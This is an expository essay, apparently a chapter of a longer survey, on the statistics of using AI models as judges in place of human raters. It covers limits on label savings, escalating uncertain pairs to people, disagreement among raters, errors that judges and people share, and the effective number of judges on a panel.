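Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any correction of this kind could save. They prove that a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

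1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This is the same limit as Kim's, because ρ² is R² when the judge's verdict is the only predictor. In the worked example ρ² is 0.42, so 400 human labels could do the work of at most about 690, however many pairs the judge rates. With 4,000 they do the work of about 650.

The paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", refers to a more specific result, that the limit is a factor of two if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. For example, an older model whose marks are right 85% of the time might mark a new model that answers 90% of questions correctly. The proof also assumes that verdicts are binary, that the researcher samples the labelled items uniformly at random, and that the estimate is unbiased and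 treats the judge as a black box.

Most pairwise comparisons between similar systems don't meet the condition on accuracy. In the example, A succeeds on 45% of pairs and B on 55%, while the judge agrees with people on 82%. The more general limit still applies, and for evenly matched systems and a judge that errs equally in both directions, it is as follows.

| Judge's agreement with people | Most that the judge can multiply the value of human labels by |
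|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

The 85% threshold also appeared in the work of Lee and colleagues because, according to the formulas, their correction by error rates beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. The best method could more than double the labels' value only above that same point. Under the conditions of Dorner and colleagues' theorem, the correction therefore never beats human labels alone.

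Outside such balanced cases, the agreement rate is a poor guide to how many human labels a judge saves. Suppose people prefer A on 90% of pairs, and a judge picks A on a random 90% without reading the answers. It agrees with people on 82% of pairs by chance, and its win rate for A is correct. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs, so it saves no human labels. The researcher can't trust the win rate either, because only human labels can show that it is right.

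Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in real data. When GPT-4 judged the six models on MT-Bench, the possible savings approached a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities for each answer instead of its single choice increased the savings, but not above a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. Larger savings are possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

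### Sending uncertain pairs to people

A judge can also handle the easy pairs and leave the hard ones to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a judge give a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest is also unsure, no judge decides it.

They set the threshold with a small set of human-labelled pairs, starting very high and lowering it as long as the data support the claim that the judge disagrees with the majority of people on no more than, say, 10% of the pairs it decides. To measure confidence, they show the judge examples of several people's preferences, have it predict how each person would vote, and combine the predictions. On AlpacaEval, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people was 0.217 when they used the model's own probabilities, and 0.095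 with this method.

On a collection of summaries, a cascade of three judges with a target of 90% agreement decided 56% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. With a target of 95%, it decided only 29%. The remaining pairs could reasonably go to human raters. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, recommended using judges this way and described the approach as little studied.

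Escalation protects the agreement rate, but the win rate can still be biased. If the judges decide 560 of 1,000 pairs and disagree with people on 10% of those, all 56 errors could favour the same system and raise its win rate by 5.6 percentage points. Human ratings of the hard pairs would not reveal this, because the judges did not decide those pairs. The researcher can solve this by having people also rate a random sample of the pairs on which the judges were confident. This amounts to Kim's two-group design with people rating every item in one group.

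### Objections to correction

The most practical objection to keeping human raters is that every new study needs new human labels, whereas a team that trusts a passed substitution test may stop collecting them. These labels cost money, and they can also become harder to get. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts evaluated models on the kinds of decisions that European executives make, notes that adding newer models becomes harder over time as researchers lose access to the original experts.

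Reusing old labels would avoid the expense, but it requires assumptions that a fresh random sample does not. Suppose the labels in the worked example came from an earlier study in which people preferred A on 60% of pairs, and the judge's error rates have stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference would estimate a win rate of about 50% instead of 45%, because the judge's average bias depends on how often people prefer A. Correcting with the judge's error rates would still give 45%. Lee and colleagues prefer this method for that reason, despite its lower precision.

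The correction fails, however, if the error rates change, as they may when the task, the answers or the judge changes. If q₀ has fallen from 0.75 to 0.65 since the earlier study, the judge's raw figure will be 60% and the corrected figure will be 53%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of the answers could cause such a change, and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also offers a version of its method that lets the judge's performance vary across kinds of output.

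If people label a fresh random sample of the pairs under study, the judge's error rates don't need to be stable, because the labelled pairs show its average errors on those pairs. The sample must be random, and most methods also assume that the researcher doesn't use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) is designed to remove that second restriction.

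A more serious objection is that the correction makes the judge's result match the human labels even when those labels are wrong. Suppose A's answer is better on 55% of pairs, but raters like B's longer answers and prefer A on only 45%. The judge's uncorrected 54% is then close to the truth, and the correction replaces it with the raters' mistaken 45%. Kim acknowledges that the design does not solve the problem of unreliable raters. Correction therefore doesn't answer critics who doubt that human picks measure quality, although it works just as well with labels from a verified answer key.

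### What a pass still adds

If people label a random sample of the pairs under study, the corrected win rate is valid whether or not the judge has passed a substitution test. The number of human labels the judge saves depends on how strongly its verdicts correlate with the human ones, which the researcher can estimate from the same labelled pairs. Passing the test doesn't show how large that saving will be, and a judge that fails can still save some labels.

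The test may also be an inefficient use of human ratings. Three raters on each of 100 pairs give 300 verdicts. If the researcher instead collected one verdict on each of 300 random pairs, they could estimate a win rate near 50% with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, without any judge. However, measuring how much people disagree requires more than one verdict per pair. If the 100 pairs are a random sample from the study, the researcher can also use them to correct the judge.

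Passing a substitution test is more useful when someone will act on individual verdicts, for example to choose which of two answers to show a user or keep as training data. Correction fixes the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. In the worked example, the judge disagrees with people on 18% of pairs even though the corrected win rate is right. A substitution test shows whether another person would have disagreed about as often.

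Passing the substitution test can also help a team that must use a judge where it cannot collect human labels, for instance to check answers as a chatbot produces them. The team cannot correct the judge on those answers and has to assume that the judge still performs as it did earlier.

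## Whose preference the judge matches when people disagree

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what inflation is. Answer A is two sentences long, while answer B is a page long and includes some history. Sixty of 100 people prefer A. An AI judge that picks A matches the majority. But if people split the same way on every pair of short and long answers, a judge that always matches the majority will never pick the long answer, even though 40% of people prefer it.

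Whether a judge is at fault for siding with the majority depends on what the verdicts are meant to represent. Omar and colleagues argue that most evaluations need a single label for each item, so only the signal that raters share matters, not their individual variation. Calderon and colleagues say that every rater's perspective counts and that the judge should match the group's collective views better than one person does, but a judge does best on their test by always siding with the majority. Critics reply that when two answers differ mainly in length, tone or style, a 60–40 split among raters is often the finding, and a judge that reports only a win for one answer loses that information.

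Omar and colleagues accept this point for studies of disagreement and offer variants of their test for such studies. The remaining dispute is about what to assume when people disagree over which of two chatbot answers is better.

### Three causes of the same split

Raters may disagree because they are careless, because the instructions are unclear or because their tastes differ. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people pick one answer and 20% pick the other. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and if the order of the answers is shuffled, Cohen's kappa is 0.36. Any of the three causes could produce these figures:

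- Everyone prefers the same answer, but each person slips on a random fifth of the pairs.
- The instructions ask for the "better" answer. Most people take this to mean the more accurate one, a fifth take it to mean the more readable one, and every pair sets accuracy against readability.
- Most people like concise answers and a fifth like detailed ones.

The causes differ in what would happen if the researcher collected more ratings.

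| Cause | Two people agree | A person repeats their own earlier pick | Two people agree after clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Unclear instructions | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Taste | 68% | 100% | 68% |

A judge that always picks the more popular answer would agree with 80% of the human picks in all three cases and pass a large enough substitution test each time. If the raters are careless, this judge is right on every pair and more accurate than any of them. If their tastes differ, it always rejects the answer that the same fifth of the people prefer.

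Knowing which rater gave each verdict can help separate careless raters from those with a minority taste. Careless raters tend to dissent on different pairs, while raters who share a minority taste dissent together on many pairs. An average agreement figure does not show this pattern, and AltRA-Test, the mixed-panel test of Omar and colleagues, does not use raters' identities. Even with identities, the pattern would not distinguish a difference in taste from a difference in how raters read the instructions.

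### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Some disagreement also arises because one person may find both verdicts acceptable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where a rater may consider more than one rating of an item reasonable or correct because the criteria have several valid interpretations. Most studies use forced choice, in which the rater must select one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable.

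Their model of a human rating has three parts. θ is the share of people who would settle on each response set after careful thought. E describes the errors they make in reporting it, and F describes how they choose one option when their set contains several. The distribution of forced picks is then

O = F × E × θ

A study that collects only forced picks observes O. Without more information about F and E, infinitely many values of θ fit O. In each of the following invented cases, nobody makes errors and 60 of 100 people pick A.

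| | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Share of the last group who pick A | Total who accept A | Total who accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real division | 60 | 40 | 0 | – | 60 | 40 |
| Mild lean to A | 20 | 0 | 80 | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60% | 100 | 100 |

Human–human agreement is 52% in every row, although 60 people would object to B in the real division and nobody would in the last row. A's lead in the last row might only mean that A appeared first.

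Forced choice can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose a judge rates both answers acceptable but always picks B when it has to choose. In the last row, everyone also finds both answers acceptable, yet the judge matches only 40% of their picks. Another judge could match most of the picks while rejecting an answer that everyone accepts.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity from the task where possible, for instance by adding a tie option and defining when to use it. Otherwise, they suggest collecting response sets from both people and the judge. For each option, the researcher calculates how often people include it and how often the judge does, then squares the difference. A judge with a low average squared difference accepts each option about as often as people do.

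### How much the choice of judge changed

To test whether this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They picked the best judge according to various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well it did in two uses. One was filtering, where the judge should allow or block the same outputs as people would. The other was estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. (A win rate is the same kind of estimate.) Judges picked using forced-choice measures performed up to 30% worse than those picked using response sets.

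The models differed greatly in how they handled indeterminate items. Guerdan and colleagues estimated that models that had rated a summary's fluency negatively would also have accepted the positive rating between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. On this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that share, on a scale from 0 to 1. On another task, which used the SNLI dataset, the same judge did best on both ordinary kappa and the estimate of prevalence.

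These results are limited evidence about human indeterminacy. Guerdan and colleagues had response sets from the models but only forced picks from people, so they assumed a range for how often someone who gave the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one, and took that range from the models. The fluency example assumes that people's forced picks fully expressed their views, so its reversal comes from the judges, whose answers changed once they could select several options. The example also uses a measure that the researchers found less dependable than a close alternative. Their model of raters assumes that all raters make errors, and choose between acceptable options, in the same way. The tasks concerned properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, so the 30% figure may not carry over to preferences between two answers.

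The experiment shows that a judge's rank can depend on whether it had to pick one option. It also suggests that collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample is an inexpensive precaution. When Guerdan and colleagues simulated this with 100 items and used them to estimate F, they selected judges almost as good as those they selected with full response sets. Response sets may take raters more effort, though, which would raise the cost of each rating.

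An earlier version of the paper points out that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it treats one forced pick per item as the truth. It would correct a judge's win rate to match people's forced picks, regardless of which row of the table above they came from.

### When people barely agree

On four of the five pairwise datasets in the AltRA-Test experiments, human agreement was well below the recommended minimum of 0.2. Omar and colleagues report these results only for completeness. They argue that when agreement is near zero, a pass justifies replacing people to save money, since using the model will change little, but the labels may contain no useful signal. They advise obtaining ratings with higher agreement before testing the judge.

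This is good advice if the raters were careless or misunderstood the task. If their tastes differ, more careful raters will disagree just as much, and the researcher can raise agreement only by asking a different question or recruiting more similar people. Either would change what the evaluation measures. Omar and colleagues themselves warn that forcing high agreement can remove the variation a study is meant to measure.

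Low agreement can also hide a clear result on some of the pairs. With balanced picks, an alpha of 0.12 corresponds to raw agreement of 56%. This could mean that about two thirds of people favour one of the answers on every pair, or that people are unanimous on 12% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The researcher needs many votes on each pair to tell these cases apart.

In the *STATe-of-Thoughts* study of persuasive arguments, people agreed on 56% of comparisons. The study's 288 raters shared a pool of only 50 pairs, so each pair averaged about 58 votes. The judge, GPT-5-mini, had an advantage probability of 0.841.

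A coin would score about 83% at this level of agreement if each pair had three raters, but that baseline does not apply here. The coin ties with the left-out person whenever it lands on the same answer, which happens half the time. When it lands on the other answer, it wins only if at least half of the remaining people chose that answer. With two people remaining, they often split evenly and hand the coin a win. With 57 remaining, even splits are rare, so the coin's score is close to

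1/2 + 1/2 × (share of people whom the rest outvote)

At 56% agreement, the others outvote a person at least about 33% of the time. The coin would therefore score at least 66%, and probably not much above 70% unless the pairs differ greatly in how one-sided they are. The judge's 84% is well above this, so its verdicts reflected something people share.

Whether the judge did better than a typical person is less certain. It matched the majority on 72% of pairs, while a typical person would be expected to match on 67% or so. With only 50 pairs, the judge's figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is larger than that lead.

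The two figures for the judge also show where it departed from the majority. It scores a win whenever it sides with the majority (72% of pairs), and also when it and the left-out person are both in the minority, which must account for the other 12.1 points. The judge was in the minority on 28% of pairs, so on those pairs about 12.1 / 28 = 43% of people were in the minority with it. It therefore departed from the majority mostly on pairs where people were almost evenly divided.

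This supports the defenders, but it does not explain why people were divided. All the arguments supported a ban on single-use plastics. People who already support a ban and people who oppose it may well find different arguments persuasive, and a single pick from the judge cannot represent both groups.

### A judge that passes overall and fails one group

A pooled test can pass a judge that does not represent a minority of the raters at all. Suppose human agreement is 0.20. Given enough items, AltRA-Test passes a judge whose average agreement with people is above 0.08. A judge whose agreement is 0.15 with 85% of the raters and zero with the other 15% has an average of about 0.13, so it passes.

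Omar and colleagues simulated a related case with two groups of raters, each with its own correct label for every item. A judge that followed the larger group passed the test at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They consider this correct when the target is the signal the groups share, but recommend a different test when the judge should represent each group.

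The group-wise variant of AltRA-Test runs the test separately within each group of raters, using only that group's ratings. DICES-350 is a dataset on chatbot safety whose raters fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. With the best prompt for each model, four models passed on its pooled ratings: the two GPT-5.6 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

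Omar and colleagues conclude that the pooled test had hidden a misalignment with this group by averaging across groups. That is plausible, but a model can also fail because the data are too uncertain to show that it is within the margin. Suppose a judge is good enough for every group and has a 90% chance of passing in each. If the results were independent, it would pass in all 13 only about a quarter of the time. Three models failed in the same group, but this is weaker evidence of misalignment than three independent failures would be, because all three were compared with the same human ratings and unusually noisy ratings in that group would have affected them all.

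The three models were also closer to failing than Gemma 3 12B. With the default prompt, they lowered the panel's agreement from 0.20 to between 0.14 and 0.16, while Gemma 3 12B raised it to 0.22. A modest drop within any group could therefore have made them fail. The pooled agreement of 0.20 is already at the recommended minimum, and agreement within some groups may be lower.

Testing each group separately takes far more ratings, because every item needs at least three from each group. The 13 groups come from four characteristics, so at least one characteristic has four or more groups. Each conversation therefore needs at least 12 ratings, compared with three for the pooled test. For 100 conversations, that is at least 1,200 ratings instead of 300. The researcher also has to know the raters' characteristics and decide which ones matter. People who like long answers may not belong to any one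 age group or gender, in which case no demographic test would reveal that the judge doesn't match their preference.

The equivalence variant, which also rejects a judge that raises agreement too much, needs no group labels but many more items than the ordinary test. Passing it also doesn't show that the judge represents the range of opinion. If Carla agrees with the other raters about as much as they agree with one another, a judge that copies her every pick represents only her but would still pass, given enough items.

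A judge that gives one pick per pair cannot reproduce a 60–40 split among people. Omar and colleagues leave to future work a test that compares the distribution of a judge's picks with that of people's picks. Running the judge many times is unlikely to be enough, because even strong judges rarely changed their verdicts between repeats in the study by Norman and colleagues. On a pair that divides people 60–40, such a judge would usually give the same pick almost every time. Asking it to predict what share of people would pick each answer seems more promising.

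### Choosing a target and asking people twice

Researchers would settle much of this dispute by stating in advance whose preference the judge should match. If the target is the majority preference, a non-inferiority test on the pooled raters is suitable, as long as people agree enough for the majority preference to be meaningful. If the target is the preference of a specific group, such as the expected users of a medical chatbot, the raters should come from that group.

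If the target is the distribution of opinion, the researcher needs many votes per pair, at least on a sample of pairs. When people split 60–40 on a pair, three randomly chosen people would still vote unanimously 28% of the time. Measuring the split on one such pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 votes.

To measure how much of the disagreement is noise, the same people should rate some of the pairs again, after enough time to forget their first picks and with the answers in a new order. Suppose two people agree on 68% of pairs, but each person repeats their own earlier pick on 90%. If everyone had the same preferences and slipped at random at the same rate, two people would also agree on 90%. Random slips therefore account for 10 of the 32 percentage points of disagreement, and stable differences between people account for the other 22.

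The researcher should also ask raters to mark every answer they find acceptable (a response set) on the repeated pairs, because someone who accepts both answers may switch between them without being careless. Giving clearer instructions on a further sample would then show how much of the stable disagreement came from people interpreting the instructions differently. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, even on pairs where they accept only one answer, the defenders are right to treat the disagreement as noise. If people repeat their choices and still disagree under clear instructions, a judge that matches the majority leaves out the minority's preferences.

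## Whether the judge and the human raters err independently

When a judge and a person pick the same answer, the match is good evidence that the answer is better only if they would have been unlikely to match on the worse one. Researchers often require the two to be independent, but that word can refer to three different conditions:

- **Separate rating:** neither sees the other's verdict before giving their own.
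- **A fresh test:** nobody has tuned the judge on the raters or items that the researcher uses to test it.
- **Independent errors:** once the right answer is fixed, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

If the judge and the human raters work separately on a fresh test, they can't agree because one copied the other or because the judge had already learned how these raters vote. They may still make the same mistake for the same reason. Researchers can design a study with separate rating and a fresh test, but they can't ensure independent errors, because those depend on how the answers affect people and models.

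### When raters see or copy the judge's verdict

Suppose two people agree on 70% of pairs, and the judge agrees with each of them on 60%. Then suppose each person copies the judge's verdict on a random fifth of the pairs. Both people think for themselves on 64% of pairs, one of them copies on 32%, and both copy on 4%. Their agreement becomes 0.64 × 70% + 0.32 × 60% + 4% = 68%. The judge's agreement with each person becomes 0.8 × 60% + 20%, which is also 68%. Copying has removed the 10-point gap, although the judge is no better.

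Raters could copy the judge in this way if they saw its verdict on screen, or if they pasted the answers into a chatbot built on the same model. Using a different chatbot would have a similar effect to the extent that its verdicts match the judge's.

Zheng and colleagues had people vote on MT-Bench before showing them GPT-4's verdict or explanation. If a vote differed from GPT-4's, the website told the rater that GPT-4 disagreed and displayed its explanation. Raters could call the explanation wrong, call it reasonable and keep their choice, or call it reasonable and ask to change. As noted earlier, they called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change in 34%, so in about 41% they accepted the explanation but kept their choice.

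This could change the agreement figures substantially. With ties included, GPT-4 disagreed with people on 34% of first-turn comparisons. If a third of those votes had moved to GPT-4's verdict, agreement would have risen from 66% to about 78%. The description of the procedure is unclear on whether a changed vote replaced the original, so the published 66% may already include such changes.

The 34% also doesn't measure how many raters had found a real mistake in their first pick. To tell raters who were corrected from those who were merely persuaded, the researchers would have had to show some raters an equally fluent argument for the verdict that GPT-4 rejected and count how many changed their minds. Raters could have carried GPT-4's criteria over to later pairs, since each judged at least 20 questions. Comparing their early and late votes would help show whether this happened.

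### When the judge has learned from the raters

Tuning a judge on human verdicts can spoil a test in two ways. If the verdicts are on the test items, the judge will agree with people more on those items than on new ones. If they are the same raters' verdicts on other items, the judge may agree with the raters just as well on new items, but it will have learned their mistakes as well as their standards.

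In the earlier 100-pair example, Ana, Ben and Carla agree with one another on 70% of pairs on average, and their majority vote matches an individual rater's pick 85% of the time. Suppose a judge would agree with an individual rater on 60% of new pairs but has memorized the majority vote for 30% of the test pairs. Its measured agreement is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 85% = 67.5%, which is 2.5 points below the raters' 70% agreement with one another, even though the judge would be 10 points below it on new pairs.

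Calderon and colleagues warn that some of their models may have been trained on SummEval and MT-Bench, because both datasets are public and popular. They think the risk is lower for most of their other datasets, which appeared after 2022 and had fewer than 50 citations each. No model passed on MT-Bench, but any exposure to it could still have raised the scores.

A judge can also learn about the raters from examples in its prompt. Calderon and colleagues gave models four items labelled with the raters' majority vote. On SummEval, the examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77, while its correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. They attribute the models' success to the examples, which brought the models' distribution of scores closer to people's. GPT-4o-mini probably learned in part how these raters use a five-point scale, which is different from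 recognizing a good summary. On MT-Bench, where raters compare two conversations instead of scoring them, GPT-4o's advantage probability was 0.78 with or without examples.

Zheng and colleagues trained the open model Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, the model kept its verdict in only 15% of cases before training and 65% afterwards. With ties excluded, the trained model matched users' votes on 85.5% of test comparisons, close to GPT-4's 87%. But such training rewards a model for predicting whatever voters pick, so if voters tend to favor confident mistakes, the model should learn to favor them too.

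Developers also train most chat models on human preferences before anyone uses them as judges. Zheng and colleagues give this training as a reason such models already match people well. It is equally a reason to expect the models to share some of people's errors.

A researcher can avoid the more direct problems by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test once on another. Omar and colleagues' proof that AltRA-Test limits false passes makes a similar assumption, that the researcher fixes the model and prompt independently of the test sample. Ideally, the test items would also be newer than the judge's training data, and the raters' verdicts would not have been used in its prompt or training.

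### When the worse answer is more appealing

Human raters and a judge can make the same mistake without any contact, because the same answers can mislead both. One MT-Bench question asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Answer A correctly gives 19 in one sentence, while Answer B works through two cases and gets 20. GPT-4 picked B, although it got 19 when Zheng and colleagues had it solve the problem alone. A person in a hurry could easily pick B too, because it looks more careful.

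To see how misleading pairs affect a substitution test, suppose the test uses 100 pairs, each with one answer that is actually better. On 80 ordinary pairs, a person picks the better answer 85% of the time. The other 20 are misleading because the worse answer is more appealing, and a person picks the better one only 30% of the time. Judge X picks the better answer on 95% of the ordinary pairs and on none of the misleading ones. Judge Y always picks the better answer.

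| | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 74.5% | 58% | 71% |
| X agrees with a person | 81.5% | 70% | 79% |
| Y agrees with a person | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| A person is right | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| X is right | 95% | 0% | 76% |
| Y is right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both judges agree with people more often than people agree with one another, so both would pass the substitution test with enough pairs. But X agrees with people more often than Y does, even though X is wrong on 24 pairs and Y is wrong on none. The advantage probability also ranks X higher, at about 97% compared with 93% for Y when there are three raters.

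Adding raters makes this worse, because the majority of a large panel would be right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. X would match that majority on about 96% of pairs and Y on about 80%.

The errors in this example are far from independent. A person is wrong on 26% of all pairs, 61% of the pairs X gets wrong, and 15% of the pairs X gets right. If the errors were independent, all three figures would be 26%.

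Independence matters because it would let the researcher work out accuracy from agreement alone. Let a and b be the shares of pairs on which two raters are right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which is the same as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If errors were independent and people were right more often than not, the 71% agreement between people would imply that each person is right 83% of the time. A researcher could then calculate the judges' accuracy from their agreement with people.

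| | Accuracy calculated from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 83% | 74% |
| Judge X | 95% | 76% |
| Judge Y | 87% | 100% |

The calculation puts X 8 points ahead of Y, when it is actually 24 points behind.

### A simulated bias that people and the judge share

Omar and colleagues tested whether a shared bias would lead AltRA-Test to pass judges that are noisier than the people they replace. They reused their four-label simulation but chose one wrong label for each item in advance as a distractor. A rater who erred gave the distractor half the time and otherwise drew a label at random. In one version both the people and the judge had this bias, and in the other only the people did. The table shows the share of simulated judges that passed each test with 200 items.

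| | Shared bias: noisier judges | Shared bias: less noisy judges | Bias in people only: noisier judges | Bias in people only: less noisy judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test | 2% | 100% | 2% | 91% |
| Leave-one-out test, margin 0.1 | 1% | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| One-sided version of He and colleagues' test | 7% | 97% | 9% | 91% |

With a shared bias, only 2% of the noisier judges passed AltRA-Test. This does not contradict Omar and colleagues' warning that the test cannot detect errors the judge shares with people, because the warning concerns items on which the distractor is the most popular choice, and the simulation has none. The noise in their main simulations never exceeds 0.5, so people give the true label at least half the time on every item.

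Suppose the four labels are equally common and people have a noise level of 0.3. They then give the true label 74% of the time and the distractor 19%, and two people agree on 58% of items. A judge with the same bias agrees with people on 48% of items if its noise level is 0.5, and on 69% if it is 0.1. The noisier judge agrees less because, although some of its mistakes coincide with people's, most agreements are still on the true label.

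Judge X agrees with human raters more often because it is wrong wherever most people are wrong. To cover that case, the simulation would need some items on which people choose the distractor more often than the true label. The 2% is therefore good evidence that AltRA-Test can handle shared errors that only a minority of raters make, but it is no evidence about pairs that mislead most people.

When only the people had the bias, all three tests passed fewer of the less noisy judges, because those judges did not share people's tendency to choose the distractor. The leave-one-out test also passed 18% of the noisier judges, but some of those may deserve to pass. An unbiased judge's random picks are sometimes right by luck, whereas people choose the distractor in half of such cases. By the simulation's formulas, people with a noise level of 0.4 are right 68% of the time on average, and an unbiased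 judge with a noise level of 0.5 is right 70% of the time. The simulation counts this judge as worse than the people even though it is slightly more accurate.

### Whether a human replacement would do any better

Defenders of substitution tests can reply that another person would find the worse answer appealing too. In the example, a person is right on 74% of pairs and X on 76%, so replacing a person with X does not reduce accuracy. A team that would otherwise rely on one person's verdicts has no reason to reject X for sharing people's errors.

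But a judge can match people on agreement and still be less accurate than they are. Suppose a third judge, Z, is right on 81% of the ordinary pairs and none of the misleading ones. Z agrees with people on 71% of pairs, as often as they agree with one another, but it is right on only 65%, 9 points below a person. It makes more mistakes than people do on the ordinary pairs, which lowers its agreement with them. It regains that agreement on the misleading pairs by always choosing the appealing answer, which people choose 70% of the time. The defenders' reply therefore works only if the judge chooses such answers about as often as a person does, and agreement alone can't show whether it does.

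Replacing three people with a single verdict from X can also remove disagreement that would help a researcher find misleading pairs. Three people would split on about 38% of the ordinary pairs but 63% of the misleading ones, so misleading pairs would be overrepresented among the split votes.

### How to find shared errors

Having an expert settle only the pairs on which the judge and a human rater differ cannot reveal the errors they share. X and a person differ on about 21 of the 100 pairs. An expert would find the person wrong on about 11 of these and X on about 9, which makes X look slightly better than a person but leaves out the misleading pairs that both got wrong. On the 79 pairs where they agree, both are wrong on about 15, or 18%. An expert who checked a random 50 of the agreed pairs would find about nine shared errors on average.

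The expert also needs some protection from whatever misled the others. An expert who works out a solution before reading the two answers should be less likely to repeat mistakes in them. In the maths trials described earlier, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20 trials when it had solved each problem separately, and in 6 of 20 when it was told to solve the problem first but could see both answers. That difference is too small to rely on, but Zheng and colleagues also saw GPT-4 copy mistakes from the answers into its own working, as it did on the integer question.

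Experts who are close to the judge's design are less useful for this purpose. Zheng and colleagues voted on some of the MT-Bench comparisons themselves. On the first turn, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with their votes 92% of the time and the recruited raters 83%. If the researchers' votes were closer to the truth, GPT-4 was probably more accurate than the raters. But the researchers also wrote the questions and GPT-4's instructions, which may explain why GPT-4 agreed with them more often. The rates were closer on the second turn, at 88% and 86%, and on both turns GPT-4's rate and the raters' rate cover different comparisons.

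Pairs with known answers allow a more direct check. The researcher can compare how often people are wrong on the pairs the judge gets wrong and on the pairs it gets right. For X these rates are 61% and 15%, and 100 pairs with one human verdict each would usually be enough to show the difference. The set has to include wrong answers that look good. The CIFAR-10H photographs are of little use for studying shared errors, because people made so few errors on them.

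When people act on an answer, researchers can also measure whether it worked. For example, they could randomly give users with the same software fault either answer A or answer B and compare how many in each group fix it. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion of the text, but it takes many users. With 100 users per answer, success rates of 60% and 50% would differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, too little to tell which answer is better.

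## Whether several judges count as several raters

A substitution test replaces one human rater with one judge. Some researchers replace a panel of people with a panel of models, or treat agreement between models as a sign that they are right. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual translation benchmark, three judges agreed with one another more closely than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 against 0.69). *M-GATE* argues that the judges' average is a reliable stand-in for human consensus because averaging within each panel cancels individual raters' noise. But averaging doesn't cancel errors that the judges share.

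### The effective number of judges

Suppose three judges each pick the better answer on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of pairs and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With nine such judges, it is right on 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right on only 80% of pairs, no matter how many judges vote.

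Most panels fall between these extremes. Score each judge 1 on a pair if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these scores have the same variance s² for all k judges, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' scores. The share of judges who are wrong then has the variance

[ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = (s²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The first term in the numerator comes from the judges' own variances, and the second from the covariances between them. For n judges with independent errors, the variance would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

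n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The formula describes the variance of an average, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it is exact only if the judges' error variances are equal. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Nine coin flips have uncorrelated errors, so they count as nine judges, although their majority vote is no more accurate than a single flip.

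### Nine models and a thousand items

The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. For these three, the right answer was the most common of 100 human labels. The fourth, RewardBench, consists of pairwise verdicts with labels fixed in advance.

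| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
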